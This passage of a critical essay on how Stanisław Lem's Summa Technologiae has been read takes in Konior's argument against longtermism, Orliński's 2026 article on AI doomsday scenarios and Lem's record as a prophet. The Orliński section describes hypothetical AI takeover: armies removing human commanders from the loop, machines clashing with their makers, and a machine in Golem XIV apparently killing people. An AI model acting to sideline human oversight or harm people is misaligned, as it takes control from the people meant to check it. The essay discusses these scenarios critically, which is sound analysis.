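Paweł Frelik's objection, in the same issue, is more damaging. He says that Lem completely ignored the social, economic and political setting of technology, although most of Lem's other writing pays attention to politics. "Completely" is too strong for the chapter on intellectronics, where Lem discusses private ownership, labour law and ruinous competition between steel mills. But the objection holds on the question of who would build and own the machines, about which Lem says little in the *Summa*.

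Majewski's monograph came out in English in 2018, but he first published it in Polish in 2007, before Zylinska's translation. He thinks the *Summa*'s main subject is "autoevolution", a planned redesign of the human species, and compares it with a movement that began in the United States in the 1980s and hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. He finds the similarities significant but accidental. He also complains that people praise Lem for accurate predictions without being able to explain what this means.

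### Konior against the long view

Bogna Konior's essay *Existential Technologies* makes the most original recent use of the book. It draws on Lem to argue against longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the interests of future generations. Her target is William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares humanity to an imprudent teenager whose choices will affect the rest of their life. She thinks this comparison assumes that people can already tell which technologies will turn out well.

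Konior takes two reasons for doubt from the *Summa*. The first is that morality changes. Lem writes that we are somewhat like the Sumerians of 5,000 years ago, but that the morality of people in the Old Stone Age would terrify us. Our descendants may be just as unlike us, so we cannot know what they will count as a good outcome. The second is that a civilisation contains a great deal that nobody intended. Konior adds an example from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Protestants who saved money to avoid luxury helped create modern capitalism, and with it a world full of luxuries.

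These are good reasons for modesty, but MacAskill accepts much of this. He recommends keeping options open and learning more because so much is uncertain. People can also be sure of a few consequences without knowing most of them. For example, we know that a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to value anything, even though we don't know what people would otherwise value in a million years.

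Konior then proposes her own category, "existential" technologies, which change the course of the whole species. People can judge technologies that provide shelter or security by how well they do it, but she thinks ordinary moral categories do not fit existential ones. She bases this on a passing remark in "Dilemmas", where Lem imagines controlling the sun and says that man has not yet *wyogromniał*, although his capacity for good and evil has grown. The verb comes from the word for "huge". Konior takes it to mean growing in stature, in the sense of becoming noble, and asks whether some technologies might ennoble people without being good or bad for anyone.

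The passage seems to count against Konior's reading of the verb, attractive as that reading is. Lem goes on to say that someone who can light and extinguish stars will also be able to destroy inhabited planets, and would then be a criminal on a cosmic scale. He is contrasting people's power with their character, and he judges the use of that power in ordinary moral terms. Konior acknowledges that he never returned to the idea. Her own argument also weakens her proposal, because if nobody can foresee what a technology will do, nobody can tell in advance which one will make people noble.

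### Did Lem describe how AI could kill people?

In September 2026 the Polish weekly *Polityka* published *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata. Lem już to opisał* ("AI, or scenarios for the end of the world. Lem has already described it") by Wojciech Orliński, a journalist and biographer of Lem. Orliński (2026) begins with the fair observation that people who look at a chatbot's window find it hard to believe it could hurt them, and that researchers who warn that AI may kill everyone tend to avoid saying how or why it would. He thinks Lem has already imagined how and why.

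Orliński bases his scenario on *Golem XIV* rather than the *Summa*. He starts with an army that wants a perfect electronic commander. On a modern battlefield, the side that decides first may win by seconds. Those seconds are lost if a computer has to explain its plan to a general and wait for the order, so the army removes the general. From about 2023 the machines and their makers begin to clash. The caption to the article's illustration lists what networks now control, including air traffic, nuclear power stations and the chemistry of tap water.

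The most convincing step in Orliński's version is the one in which the army removes the general, and it adds a new reason to those in the *Summa*. In the *Summa*, people stop overruling the Regulator because its advice is usually better than their own judgement. Orliński's army would remove the general even if his judgement were excellent, because he is too slow, and an army that kept him would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

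The novel is weak evidence that intelligent machines would massacre people, though. Golem refuses to fight, and the people who die are terrorists whom Honest Annie may have killed for bothering her. Lem doesn't show why a machine would go on to kill people who left it alone.

Orliński also suggests that Lem inspired today's warnings. This is conjecture, based on Lem's popularity in Silicon Valley and the fact that some leading AI researchers, such as Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, are Polish. ИноСМИ's *"Он убьет нас всех". Сценарий конца света уже описал писатель-фантаст Лем* (2026), a Russian translation of the article, softens the claim slightly with the word "partly". But a shared nationality doesn't show that Zaremba or Pachocki took the idea from Lem, and the warnings are older than their careers, since Wiener published his in 1960. Billings's experience at the 2007 summit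 also counts against the theory. Hardly anyone there knew Lem, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people Billings talked to, was already worried that artificial minds might destroy the planet.

### How good a prophet?

Lem's official website, lem.pl, presents the *Summa* as a "prophecy" of the successes of biotechnology and computing, and Lem encouraged this view. In a 1992 remark quoted by Prisco, he called the book remarkably successful because "so much of what I wrote there has in the meantime come true."

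A list of correct predictions is weak evidence of foresight unless it comes with a list of the wrong ones. Suppose an author makes 200 loose predictions, and each has a one in ten chance of resembling something that exists fifty years later. About twenty will seem to have come true by luck alone, which is enough to fill a review. The *Summa* contains very many predictions, few of them dated.

Readers can also make a prediction seem more accurate after the event. Orliński credits Lem with foreseeing "fabless" companies such as Nvidia, which design chips and pay other firms to make them. He cites the passage in *Golem XIV* about engineers who simulate new computers instead of building them. But Nvidia's chips do get built, by a contractor in Taiwan. The passage is much closer to how people now train neural networks, and Orliński could have credited Lem with foreseeing that instead.

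Even Lem's most famous success, his prediction of virtual reality, was less isolated than he suggested. Leś points out that in 1935 the American writer Stanley Weinbaum described goggles that put the wearer inside a story, and that Daniel Galouye published *Simulacron-3*, a novel about a simulated world, in the same year as the *Summa*. Kandel thinks Lem prophesied things fifty years ahead, but he told Clarke that the concepts behind virtual reality were already around. Kandel finds Lem special because he worked out the consequences for people and for ethics so deeply.

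Lem's way of looking at technology is a better reason to read the *Summa* than its accuracy. The New Inquiry values his unusual perspective as a writer of fiction, and observes that a prophecy loses much of its interest once it comes true. Spider's Web's *Zamiast baz na Marsie dostaliśmy cyfrowy nadzór* (2026) makes a similar point about Polish science fiction in general. It argues that good science fiction rarely announces what will happen and more often explores what would become of people if some tendency were taken to its extreme. Lem's story of a machine that spreads a tooth medicine to lower the birth rate is an example. Nobody has built that machine, but the story gives designers a reason to ask what else a target they set might reward.
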